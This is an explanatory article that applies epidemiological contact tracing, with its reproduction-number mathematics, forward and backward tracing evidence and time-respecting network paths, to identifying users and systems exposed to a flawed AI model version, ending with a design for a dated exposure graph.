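# Contact tracing as a model for finding who was exposed to a flawed AI model version

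## Contact tracing, model versions and what exposure means

Contact tracing is the public-health practice of finding people whom an infectious person may have exposed to a disease, so that health workers can warn, test or treat them before it spreads further. An AI provider faces a similar task when it learns that a model version it served for several days was flawed. It has to find the people who read that version's answers, the companies that ran it inside their own products, and anyone who built another model from it.

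A minor case from 2026 has most of the elements of a contact-tracing problem. On September 22, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to software developers. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The bug was in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations and retry the affected workflows. Judging by that entry, customers had to do the tracing themselves. For example, a firm that had used GPT-6 Luna to read scanned invoices would have had to notice the entry, work out which jobs from those days involved images, and decide which to run again. In March 2026, OpenAI had fixed a small image bug in an earlier model, GPT-5.4, eight days after the model's release, and told customers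 they did not need to do anything.

There appears to be no established literature on tracing who was exposed to a flawed model version. Epidemiologists have a developed method for tracing exposure to disease, and AI providers publish documentation and incident reports, but the connection between the two is an analogy. Terms such as "exposed" and "exposure window" are borrowed from epidemiology, and the AI industry does not already use them in this sense.

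### The vocabulary of tracing

The World Health Organization's 2024 guideline on contact tracing defines the practice as "the systematic process of identifying, assessing, managing, and supporting" the contacts of infectious people. Tracers start from an index case, the first confirmed patient they learn of. This patient may not be the source of the outbreak. *First known COVID-19 case and contact tracing efforts in İstanbul, Turkey* describes an index case, Patient B, who was the first person with a confirmed positive test, and a source case, Patient A, who had brought the virus back from a trip abroad. Health workers traced the contacts of both at once because the two had spent time together and met the same people.

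WHO defines a contact as an exposure, meaning an interaction with an infected person or a contaminated environment during a given period and in a manner that makes transmission likely. Tracers must turn this into a rule they can apply over the telephone, and the rule depends on the disease. For Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, it covered anyone who had touched a patient, or a patient's clothes or sheets, in the past 21 days. The British rule for measles covers face-to-face contact of any length, or more than 15 minutes in a small room, from four days before the rash to four days after. For COVID-19 in England in 2021, according to *PCR testing of traced contacts for SARS-CoV-2 in England*, contacts included anyone who had been within one meter of the patient, spent more than 15 minutes within two meters, or shared a car or an airplane with them, up to two days before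 the positive test.

All three rules set a time limit. The direct counterpart for models is the exposure window, the period in which a given user or system could have received the flawed version. For the September image bug, this window was at most about three days for developers who began using the models at release.

A broad definition of a contact catches nearly everyone who was infected, but health workers also end up monitoring many people who were not, while a narrow one wastes less effort but misses some of the infected. According to WHO, the right balance depends on the severity of the disease and the resources available, so no single definition suits every purpose. The definition still has to be explicit, but only 244 of the 378 studies in the review *Contact tracing strategies for infectious diseases* reported how they defined a contact person.

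Someone exposed to an infectious person may or may not catch the disease, and for a while nobody can tell which. The incubation period runs from exposure to the first symptoms, and the latent period runs from infection to when the person can infect others. Because of this uncertainty about who is infected, health authorities distinguish quarantine from isolation. WHO (2021) defines quarantine as the separation of people who are not ill but may have been exposed, while isolation is for people who are ill or infected.

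Forward tracing follows links from a known source to everyone it may have reached. In medicine, this means going from the index case to the people that patient met while infectious. Backward tracing follows links from known cases to the source they share. Usage varies a little. *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice* (Boelsums, van de Luitgaarden and colleagues, 2023) includes a second step in the backward method, in which tracers go forward from the source to the other people it infected. WHO regards all contact tracing as forward ("downstream") and leaves the search for an origin to a separate activity, case investigation. A model provider could need either direction. Engineers who have found the faulty version trace forward to its users, but if they have only complaints, they must first trace backward to whatever the complaints have in common.

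Tracing a disease back to its source relies heavily on patients' memories. Boelsums and colleagues studied 7,448 people with COVID-19 whom tracers interviewed in the Rotterdam area in February and March 2021. About 47% named a source whom the health service had already registered as a case, and 30% could not name one at all. A dedicated team then followed up 979 patients who had suggested somebody new. It identified 133 potential sources but found no new infections, and the full process took about one extra working day per index case. The Netherlands was in partial lockdown at the time and the health service already knew more than half of the sources, so backward tracing might find more infections elsewhere.

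### How a model reaches people

The core of a language model is its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Someone has to run them on a computer for the model to produce answers, and the ways a model reaches users differ mainly in who runs the weights.

The most familiar way to use a model is through a hosted chat service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the user types into a website or app and the provider runs the model on servers it controls. Companies more often use the application programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests to the provider and receives responses. Cloud companies also offer access to models. Anthropic's models are available through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and OpenAI's came to Bedrock in June 2026. A customer who uses a model this way may deal only with the cloud company and never with the model's developer.

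Other companies build applications on the API and the cloud platforms, such as a bank's help desk, a coding tool or a transcription service. The people who use these applications may not know which model they are using, and the model's provider may know only the company that pays for the requests. Some intermediaries only pass requests along. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to many providers' models through a single interface.

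The remaining route is downloading the model. Some developers publish their weights, which anyone can copy and run on their own machines, where the developer can't see them being used. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the website Hugging Face as the de facto distribution hub for such models.

The route matters because a flaw can be common on one and almost absent on another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A second bug, which inserted Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions,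 did not affect the third-party cloud platforms.

The pattern was different the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three flaws that affected Claude Code (the company's coding agent) and two related products, but not the API. In either year, a list of everyone who had used the model in question would have included many people who were not exposed.

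### Versions and the names that point to them

For tracing, a model version is the exact combination of components that produced a response: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), settings such as how much the model reasons before it answers, the serving software that runs the weights, and the client software through which the user reaches the model. People often use "version" to mean only a particular set of weights, which is too narrow here because the other components also affect the response.

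On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the line hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. The model was still called Claude Opus 4.7, but in Claude Code it was a different version for those four days. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates a reduction in the default reasoning effort to March 4, its reversal to April 7, and a faulty caching change to March 26. Anthropic fixed the caching fault on April 10. Introducing and removing these three flaws alone changed Claude Code six times in under seven weeks.

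An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a new version without the customer changing anything. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the alias `chat-latest` points to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI regularly replaces that model. The company released a snapshot (a fixed copy of a model) under that name on May 5, 2026, and released replacements on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7. A customer who sent every request to `chat-latest` from May to October therefore used five snapshots under one name. An alias can also point to another alias. OpenRouter sells access under its own name that leads to OpenAI's alias, so each replacement passes through two companies without the customer doing anything.

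A pinned version is a model version that a customer has chosen and that does not update by itself. An example is `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, whose name includes the snapshot date. But a name's format doesn't reliably show whether a version is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is a pinned snapshot. One snapshot can also have several names. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google's cloud, and Bedrock uses a third format. Anyone searching logs across companies has to match up these names first.

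A pinned model's behavior can also change in ways customers might not expect. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but it does change the surrounding software, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word, and it acknowledges that these changes occasionally alter the model's behavior slightly. OpenAI repaired the image bug in GPT-6 Sol without renaming the model, so a customer who logs only the model's name cannot distinguish a response given on September 24 from one given on September 26. The log also needs the time of each response and ideally some record of the serving software, which the customer usually cannot see.

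A derived model is one that someone has made from another model. They may fine-tune the original (train it further on new examples), distill it (train a second model to imitate its outputs), merge it with other models, or compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. For example, a company that downloads Meta's Llama 3 and trains it further on a set of instructions has made a derived model. Cesarano and Monperrus call the record of which models were made from which a lineage graph, and they judge that current software keeps only a partial one.

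A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one. On September 2, 2025, Anthropic rolled back the server change that had caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters. Different models may be rolled back on different days. For a third bug that summer, in the software that selects each word, Anthropic rolled back Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Claude Opus 3 on September 12, so that bug had at least two exposure windows.

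### Exposed and affected

A person, company or system is exposed if it received output from the flawed version or built on it, whether or not harm followed. An exposed party is affected if the flaw harmed it or its work. This follows WHO's distinction between a contact and an infected contact. A customer who sent GPT-6 Luna only text on September 23 was exposed to a version with an image bug but was not affected by it. The firm with the scanned invoices was also exposed, and it was affected if the model misread an amount and the error went into the accounts.

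The people exposed to a flawed version are easy to confuse with a wider group, everyone who used the model during the exposure window. When Anthropic's router misdirected Sonnet 4 requests, most requests still went to the right servers, even in the worst hour, and many customers used the model that day without receiving a flawed response. The share of requests affected can also understate how many people were exposed, because one person sends many requests. The misrouting began at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server before it ended.

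A provider may find a fault and still be unable to determine who was exposed. Anthropic confirmed that the word-selection bug had affected Haiku 3.5. It believed the bug could also have affected some Sonnet 4 traffic, and rolled that model back even though its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. People who used Sonnet 4 in those weeks are therefore only possible contacts, and an accurate contact list would have to mark them as such.

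### Where a model differs from a disease

Four differences affect how much of the epidemiological method applies to AI models, though each may have exceptions. Exposure runs one way, from the provider through any intermediaries to the user. Most exposed users do not expose anyone else, since reading a bad answer does not by itself make the reader a source of more. The provider may hold complete logs of which account received which response, while a disease tracer relies on what patients remember and are willing to tell. The provider can also withdraw a hosted version for everyone at once.

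## How epidemic models trace contacts forward and backward

Epidemiologists developed the mathematics of contact tracing for infections, which each newly infected person can pass on. Results that depend on this onward spread need care when applied to software. Other results depend only on some people having far more contacts than others, so they hold for networks in general, including those whose links carry API responses.

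### Infection on a contact network

A contact network represents each person as a node and each contact between two people as a link. The SEIR model puts everyone on the network into one of four states. Susceptible people can catch the disease. Exposed people have caught it but can't yet pass it on. Infectious people can infect their susceptible neighbors, and recovered people can neither catch nor spread it. "Exposed" is narrower here than in contact tracing, where it includes people who never caught the disease.

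A simulation of the model runs in small time steps. At each step, every infectious person has some chance of infecting each susceptible neighbor, and people move from exposed to infectious to recovered after periods the modeler chooses to fit the disease. For COVID-19 among students, for instance, *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) sets the average incubation period to one day and the average infectious period to five. A simpler version, the SIR model, leaves out the exposed state.

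The usual measure of spread is the reproduction number, R. *Maximizing and evaluating the impact of test-trace-isolate programs* (Grantz, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines R as the average number of new infections that one infected person causes. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. If R stays below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Contact tracing aims to lower R by reaching infected people before they cause most of the infections they otherwise would.

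### How much forward tracing can lower R

A short calculation shows what limits forward tracing. Suppose health workers detect a share d of all cases, and for each detected case they trace a share c of the people whom that case infected. They then reach a share dc of each new generation of infected people. Suppose also that isolation prevents a share e of the infections a traced person would otherwise have caused. A traced person infects R(1 − e) others on average, and an untraced person infects R. Averaging over the whole generation gives

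R × [(1 − dc) + dc(1 − e)] = R(1 − dce).

If R is 2, d is 0.6, c is 0.7 and e is 0.6, the product dce is about 0.25 and R falls to about 1.5. These are respectable figures for a tracing program, but the epidemic still grows. To bring R below 1, the product has to exceed one half, which takes about 80% on all three measures.

The formula is a simplification. Among COVID-19 models, the most similar published formula is probably the one in *Modeling Contact Tracing Strategies for COVID-19*, which also combines the share of cases detected, the share of contacts traced and the efficacy of isolation. In both, tracing cuts R by the same percentage whatever its starting value. With the values above, the cut is about 25% whether R starts at 2 or at 4.

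The formula leaves out several things. Detected cases isolate too, which prevents infections even if no one traces their contacts. A traced contact who turns out to be infected is a newly detected case, so tracing can continue down the chain. People who avoid tests may also avoid tracers, in which case d and c are not independent. The formula also leaves out differences in how many contacts people have and the burden of quarantining people who never caught the disease.

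Grantz and colleagues include the first two of these effects. Their model sorts infected people into those detected by testing, those quarantined as traced contacts, and those nobody has found. It calculates how many infections each group causes and which group the newly infected join, and repeats this until the proportions settle, usually within ten generations. In the simple formula, improving d, c or e by a tenth has the same effect. In the fuller model, R responds most to the share of cases detected in almost every scenario, because an undetected case neither isolates nor leads tracers to anyone. If R starts at 2.5, health workers would have to isolate at least 60% of cases to bring it below 1, even if they quarantined every contact.

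Real programs miss many contacts. *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium* covers about a million cases from September 2020 to December 2021 and reports that tracers reached 76.4% of the registered high-risk contacts. The true value of c must have been lower, because patients do not name everyone they infect.

### Delay and infection before symptoms

The quantity e depends mostly on how soon tracers reach contacts. If 40% of the infections a contact would cause happen before a tracer calls, e can't be higher than 0.6, even if the contact isolates perfectly from then on. If only three in four contacts follow the advice to isolate, e drops to 0.45, and R in the example above is about 1.6 instead of 1.5.

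Transmission before symptoms makes this worse because tracing usually starts with a patient who feels ill and may have infected others a day or two earlier. While tracers wait for a test result, interview the patient and call each contact, some contacts become infectious without feeling ill. For COVID-19, most transmission happens in the days just before and after symptoms begin, so Grantz and colleagues find large gains from isolating cases within four days of symptoms but little difference between six, eight and ten days. If tracers quarantine only half of contacts, no program in their model brings R from 2.5 to below 1 unless the average case isolates within 2.6 days.

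*Test-trace-isolate-quarantine (TTIQ) intervention strategies after symptomatic COVID-19 case identification* (Ashcroft, Lehtinen and Bonhoeffer, 2022) estimates that a TTIQ program could at best contain a disease with an R of about 4.2, if every contact went into quarantine the moment the index case developed symptoms. With more realistic delays and fewer than 60% of contacts quarantined, most of the benefit comes from testing and isolating the cases themselves.

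Tracers who rely on a test can miss infections by testing too early. A contact tested soon after infection is likely to get a negative result, because the virus has not yet multiplied enough to detect. In the model from *Harnessing peak transmission around symptom onset for non-pharmaceutical intervention and containment*, testing contacts works best three days after they met the infected person.

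### Why tracing backward finds people with many contacts

In 1991 the sociologist Scott Feld pointed out that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. This friendship paradox arises because somebody with ten friends is on ten people's lists of friends, while somebody with two is on only two.

Let p_k be the probability that a randomly chosen person has k contacts. Following a randomly chosen link leads to a person with k contacts with probability proportional to k·p_k, because that person is at the end of k links. According to *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026), the average number of contacts of a person reached this way exceeds the ordinary average by the variance divided by that average. It is therefore higher unless everyone has the same number of contacts.

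An infection also travels along links, so its chance of reaching someone with k contacts is also proportional to k·p_k. Tracing backward from a patient to the infector adds a second bias. An infector with k contacts caught the disease from one of them and can infect the other k − 1. Tracers could start from any of the people infected and arrive at the same infector. The chance of arriving at an infector with k contacts is therefore proportional to k(k − 1)·p_k, as Kojaku and colleagues show. This holds even if the disease doesn't pass along every link, as long as the chance of transmission is the same on all links, because it then scales every weight equally.

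Suppose 90% of people have 2 contacts and the other 10% have 10. When a tracer follows a link, the relative chances of reaching the first and second groups are 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and 10 × 0.1 = 1. When the tracer works back to an infector, they are 2 × 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 and 10 × 9 × 0.1 = 9.

| How tracers arrive at a person | Weight | People with 2 contacts | People with 10 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking someone at random | p_k | 90% | 10% |
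| Following a link | k·p_k | 64% | 36% |
| Tracing back to an infector | k(k − 1)·p_k | 17% | 83% |

Backward tracing helps because tracers can then look for other people the infector infected. An infector with ten contacts may have infected eight people besides the patient who led tracers there, while one with two contacts has infected nobody else. If every link transmits, going back from a patient to the infector and then forward finds 6.7 other infected people on average, compared with 3.9 when going forward from the same patient. Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of COVID-19, in which a few people cause most infections. In their model, forward tracing can find at most R people per index case on average, and backward tracing raises that maximum by a factor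 of two to three.

The best-known example is South Korea's Patient 31, the first person from an event at the Shincheonji Church to test positive. Tracing from her case led health workers to an outbreak of more than 5,000 infections, over half of the country's total at the time.

Tracers often can't tell who infected whom. Kojaku and colleagues suggest counting how often each contact is named, since a person who infected many patients will be on many of their contact lists. In their simulations, the people listed most often had about as many contacts as the true infectors. Counting also works for places, and investigators do something similar when they look for the common source of an outbreak.

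### Networks in which links run one way

The links so far could carry the disease in either direction, but some contacts transmit it only or mainly one way. A courier may leave a virus on a parcel without catching anything from the customer, and a simple mask protects other people more than its wearer. Allard, Moore and colleagues (2020) therefore count the links in each direction separately in *The role of directionality, heterogeneity and correlations in epidemic risk and spread*. A person's risk is the number of their in-links, which come from everyone who could infect them. Their spread is the number of their out-links, which go to everyone they could infect.

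Following a link forward reaches people in proportion to their in-links, and following one backward reaches people in proportion to their out-links. Suppose everyone has two in-links, but 90% of people have one out-link and 10% have eleven. Forward tracing then reaches someone with eleven out-links 10% of the time, the same as picking at random, while backward tracing does so 55% of the time. This is why Allard and colleagues consider backward tracing more important when people's risk of infection is only loosely related to how much they spread it. If the source must itself have caught the infection through the network, the chance of reaching it is proportional to its in-links times its out-links, the one-way counterpart of k(k − 1).

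The same product determines R. In a one-way network where every link transmits, R is the average product of each person's in-links and out-links, divided by the average number of in-links. A person adds nothing to R if either their risk or their spread is zero, however high the other is.

Allard and colleagues do not discuss software, but their formula gives a sensible answer for a released model. If a provider has no in-links and serves 1,000 users who pass nothing on, every party has either no in-links or no out-links, so R is zero even though a flaw could reach 1,000 people. If one of those users is a company that passes the output to 50 customers, R rises to about 0.05. R measures onward spread, so it is a poor guide to how many people a single source has reached. The backward bias, however, is about as strong as it can be, since 1,000 of the 1,050 links lead back to the provider.

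### A dispute over simulated epidemics

Kojaku and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many infections backward tracing prevents. Their largest contact network had 250,000 people and was built by a standard method in which newcomers are more likely to link to people who already have many contacts. As a result, most people had only a few links, while a small number had very many. The simulated health workers detected some of the infections, listed those patients' contacts, and at regular intervals isolated the people listed most often. Without tracing, the disease infected about 30% of the population at its peak. Tracing at least half of the contacts lowered that peak by more than 70%, and isolating only ten extra people at a time still had a clear effect.

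Another simulation involved 200,000 people who met at 50,000 gatherings of very different sizes. The chance of tracing a gathering grows roughly with the square of its attendance, so tracers tend to find the large ones. Acting on only ten gatherings at a time again slowed the epidemic substantially.

A third test used real contact data from researchers in Copenhagen, who had used Bluetooth signals from university students' phones to record who was near whom. Contacts were spread fairly evenly among the 567 students with good enough data, which should weaken the bias. Isolating detected cases lowered the peak by about 15%, and adding contact tracing lowered it by about 50%. The benefit soon levelled off, and tracing a larger share of contacts put more students into isolation but prevented hardly any more infections.

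Kojaku and colleagues concluded from these results that backward tracing is "profoundly more effective" than forward tracing, and that tracing prevents more infections per isolated person than case isolation alone.

Juul and Strogatz (2022), in *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, accept the k(k − 1)·p_k result but reject both conclusions. They object to the order of events in the simulations. Kojaku's group first ran each epidemic to its end without tracing and recorded who infected whom. They then applied the tracing, and whenever it isolated someone, they deleted every later infection that descended from that person. But suppose Anna infects Ben, who shares an office with Carl, and Carl is also infectious. Isolating Anna in time stops her from infecting Ben, but Carl may still infect him the next day. Deleting Ben's infection and all those that descended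 from it therefore overstates what the tracing achieved.

Juul and Strogatz ran the epidemic and the tracing at the same time on a similar network of 250,000 people, and each isolation prevented about 2 infections. To check whether some other difference between the two models explained the lower estimate, they also ran their own model in the original order, and the estimate rose to about 24. This is convincing evidence that the original order inflated the benefit roughly tenfold.

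They also compared the two directions. Backward tracing did slightly better when patients were equally infectious on every day of their illness. Forward tracing did better in a version of the disease modeled on COVID-19, in which patients had no symptoms for the first half of their infectious period and were most infectious around the time symptoms began. An infector caught the disease before the patient who led tracers to them, so more of the infector's infectious period is over by the time the tracers arrive.

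The direction of tracing made little difference to the total number of infections. With constant infectiousness, an average of 94,304 people caught the disease under forward tracing and 93,454 under backward tracing. With the COVID-like pattern, the averages were 92,851 and 94,357. The simulated health workers detected only 5% of cases, so there were few cases to trace from in either direction.

The network's structure also mattered. On a network with the same average number of contacts but no highly connected people, forward tracing outperformed backward tracing even under constant infectiousness. The original simulations never released uninfected people from quarantine. When Juul and Strogatz released them after four days, simple case isolation prevented 1.72 infections per isolated person and contact tracing prevented 1.54.

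In Juul and Strogatz's comparison, backward tracers isolated the infector but did not then trace the other people the infector had reached, which is where most of the benefit should lie. Juul and Strogatz leave the value of that second step open. *Contact tracing & super-spreaders in the branching-process model* suggests that it is essential. In that model, neither forward nor backward tracing alone is enough to handle super-spreading events, and in extreme cases backward tracing alone has no effect.

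Backward tracing did worse under COVID-like conditions because an infector soon stops being infectious. That part of the dispute doesn't apply to a flawed model version, which keeps giving faulty answers until someone fixes or withdraws it. Finding the source late is therefore still worthwhile.

### Evidence from real outbreaks

Field studies of tracing are scarce and hard to interpret, mainly because governments tend to expand tracing when they impose other measures. Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, reviewed 55 studies that compared tracing with no tracing or with another form of it. Only five concerned COVID-19, and the rest concerned tuberculosis and sexually transmitted infections. The studies found no difference for most outcomes, though several found less tuberculosis where health workers traced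 contacts. A separate review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, found 13 studies of contact tracing for COVID-19, 12 of them models, and judged the evidence inconclusive.

In the autumn of 2020, an accident in England created something close to an experiment in contact tracing. The health authorities were sending test results to the national tracing service in an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and any rows beyond that limit were lost. Between September 25 and October 2, the tracing service did not receive 15,841 positive cases, 15 to 20% of the total. The patients got their results as usual, but tracers did not reach their contacts, an estimated 48,000 people, in time. Some areas lost a much larger share of their cases than others, apparently by chance, so researchers could compare them.

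*Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) did this for 315 local districts and found that infections and deaths rose faster where more cases had gone missing. It attributes about 127,000 to 185,000 additional infections and about 1,500 to 2,050 additional deaths to the error. Fetzer and Graeber warn against taking these numbers at face value, because infections spread between areas and grow nonlinearly. The later journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), reports that properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections over six weeks and 66% fewer deaths than cases the system initially missed.

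In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) used individual records to study the same error and found a much smaller effect. They compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 unaffected cases from the same days. Tracing took six days from the test in the delayed group and three days in the comparison group. Tracers completed their work with 51% of contacts in the delayed group and 58% in the comparison group.

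The delay could do the most harm to the people whom those late-notified contacts later met. Outside the household, the attack rate (the share of exposed people who became infected) was 7.9% in this group and 5.9% where tracing ran normally. Within households it was slightly lower in the delayed group, and the overall rates were almost identical, at 5.8% and 5.7%. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly either.

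The two studies' estimates differ greatly. Fetzer and Graeber's lower estimate of 127,000 additional infections comes to about eight for every delayed case. In Findlater and colleagues' data, the two-percentage-point difference outside households applies to 1,388 people, which is about 28 additional infections in all, too few to grow to 127,000 even over several weeks.

The individual records miss some transmission, because they include only contacts whom patients named, and about half of the contacts never completed tracing. They would miss most super-spreading at events where people did not know each other. The comparison of districts includes this transmission, but it can also reflect other reasons why cases rose faster in some places, at a time when they were rising across the country. Nunns and colleagues rate the district study as moderate in quality and the individual one as weak,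 but these ratings do little to settle which estimate is right. The modest increase outside households seems the safer finding. Both studies measure the effect of late tracing, and neither compares tracing with no tracing.

The best field evidence on backward tracing comes from the Belgian university city of Leuven. Tracers there normally asked patients whom they had met since two days before their symptoms or test. For *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19* (Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues, 2022), the tracers went back seven days instead, far enough to include when most patients caught the virus. They did this for 659 infected students from February to May 2021.

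Tracing the five additional days identified 49% more contacts and 42% more cases. Of the additional contacts, 14.6% tested positive, close to the 17.2% among contacts from the usual window. Both rates were well above the 6.5% among students who got tested because they felt ill, so testing contacts found more cases per test. Contacts who had been at an event where the patient probably caught the virus were the most likely to be infected, at 27.5%.

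Few of the additional cases seem to have infected the patients. Judging by when their symptoms began, most had probably caught the virus from the same source as the patient. The tracers therefore found other people infected by that source without first identifying it, which takes less work than the two-step search in the models.

The drawback, as Juul and Strogatz's simulations would predict, was that tracers found infected people from the earlier days an average of 1.8 days further into their illness, when they had 28% less onward transmission ahead of them. When Raymenants and colleagues put their data into a model in which tracing continues from each new case, the longer window averted 38% more infections but required tracing 78% more contacts and 67% more tests.

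The study counted cases found and did not measure whether the epidemic slowed. Its subjects were young, mostly unvaccinated and living under restrictions that limited their casual contacts, which makes tracing easier. In later periods, when the Omicron variant dominated, 13.3% of the additional contacts tested positive, a rate now significantly lower than that among students with symptoms.

The Leuven result contrasts with the Rotterdam pilot by Boelsums and colleagues, in which following up newly suggested sources uncovered no new infections. Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, attribute the Dutch result partly to the lockdown. Most suspected sources were relatives, classmates or colleagues who tended to test themselves as soon as a case appeared. They argue that backward tracing should help most where people catch the disease from strangers in places such as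 bars and restaurants, because health authorities are unlikely to learn of those infections any other way.

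## Building an exposure graph for a released model

Veterinarians already trace disease through networks of dated, one-way links. When a farm sells cattle, the animals go from the seller to the buyer on a known day, and many countries keep a register of these movements. *EpiContactTrace* (Nöremark and Widgren, 2014) describes a program that searches such a register for the farms an infected herd may have reached and the farms that may have infected it. The program needs only the source, destination and date of each movement. It can also analyze other kinds of contact recorded with the same three facts, which a model provider's logs could supply.

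Nobody appears to have published an exposure graph for a released AI model. Anyone building one would therefore have to make design choices that the veterinary literature does not settle, such as what counts as a node and when a link stops carrying a flaw.

### Why the links need dates

A map of who deals with whom can show routes that never existed if it leaves out dates. Suppose B sends animals to C in May, and A sends animals to B in June. The map shows a route from A to C, but no infection could have followed it, because B's shipment left before A's arrived. *Temporal Networks* (Holme and Saramäki, 2011) reviews the mathematics of networks with dated links. A time-respecting path is a chain of links in which each step happens no earlier than the one before it. A complete forward trace from a node finds its set of influence, which is every node that such paths can reach from it. A complete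 backward trace finds its source set, which is every node that could have reached it.

*Disease spread through animal movements* (2016) uses four years of pig sales among nearly 98,000 German farms and other premises to measure how much leaving out the dates of sales exaggerates the potential size of an outbreak. In the undated network, 26% of the paths are impossible because they don't follow the order of the sales. On average, an outbreak could reach about 23,150 premises in the undated network, about 35% more than the roughly 17,190 it could reach in the dated one.

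Ignoring dates would probably cause less error for AI models than for the pig network. The undated pig network was fairly accurate over periods of less than three days, when nearly all paths consist of a single sale, which cannot be out of order. Many routes from a provider to a user are just as short. An exposure graph also has to distinguish versions, and leaving them out is likely to cause more error than leaving out dates, because the graph would include every customer who was using a different version that week.

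### Nodes and links

An exposure graph is a directed, time-stamped graph that shows how a model version and its products reached users and other systems. Its nodes are model versions, requests, accounts, applications, derived models and stored outputs. A stored output is an answer that someone keeps, such as a report in a shared folder, code in a product or an example in a training set. Four kinds of link connect the nodes.

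| Link | From | To | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served | A model version | A request, then the account, application or stored output that receives the answer | When the model produced the answer |
| Built on | A model version or an application | An application | The period of use |
| Derived from | A parent model | A derived model | The start and length of the training or conversion |
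| Reused | A stored output | The account, application or model that uses it later | When each use happened |

Each link points in the direction the flaw could travel, so a "derived from" link runs from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the same direction but defines a model tree, in which every model except the root has exactly one parent. An exposure graph has to allow several parents, because a merged model inherits from every model merged into it and, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a distilled model depends on both the model it imitates and the dataset used for the imitation. The tree definition also assumes that no intermediate model is missing, but more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (2026).

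Each request can link directly to the version that answered it, so aliases do not need their own nodes. OpenAI replaced the model behind `chat-latest` again on November 24, 2026, so requests from November 23 and November 25 belong to different version nodes even though customers used the same name. Each link should record when the model produced the answer, which may be well after the customer asked. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering lower prices to customers who let a request finish within a window of two or eight hours, and a rollback could happen during that window.

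Duplicate nodes can hide real paths. *T-Racing* (Candeloro, Savini and colleagues, 2025) describes an Italian livestock-tracing tool whose source data list animals by owner. If two owners keep animals on the same holding, the holding appears as two separate nodes, and a disease that passed between their herds seems to stop at the first one. The tool can merge such nodes into one for each physical location. A model provider would similarly have to merge the different names of one snapshot and the various accounts of one customer.

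An application, by contrast, should have a separate node for each model version it ran on, with each user attached to the node for the version running on the day they used it. Suppose a travel app runs on a flawed version one week and on its replacement the next. If the app has a single node, a traveler who first opens it in the second week will seem exposed, because the app received flawed answers before it served that traveler. But an app that only passes answers along stops passing on faulty ones when its model is replaced, unlike a herd, which can remain infected long after a sick animal arrives.

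Accounts have no outgoing links, because reading a bad answer exposes nobody else. If the reader saves the answer and a colleague relies on it a month later, the link to the colleague starts from the stored output.

### Finding every exposed node

A node is exposed if a time-respecting path leads to it from the flawed version. A fast standard method finds all such nodes. *Path Problems in Temporal Graphs* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues) studies how to compute paths in networks with dated links. *Beer Path Problems in Temporal Graphs* (D'Ascenzo, Italiano and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier paper's algorithm for earliest arrival times to searches with several starting points.

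D'Ascenzo and colleagues write a link as (u, v, t, λ), which means that it leaves node u at time t and arrives at node v after time λ. For an answer from a hosted model, λ is close to zero. For a training run that starts on Monday and takes two days, λ is two days, so the new model cannot expose anyone before Wednesday. Let V be the flawed version and T(v) the earliest time node v was exposed. The algorithm, adapted to model versions, has five steps.

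1. Match each request to the version that answered it. A request that went to a pinned older version, or to the replacement after a rollback, gets a link from that version and none from V, so paths from V stop there.
2. Sort all links by their starting time t.
3. Set T(V) to the time V entered service. Set T to infinity for every other node.
4. Go through the links in order. For each link (u, v, t, λ), check whether T(u) ≤ t. If it is, set T(v) to t + λ, unless T(v) is already earlier.
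5. After the last link, every node with a finite T is exposed.

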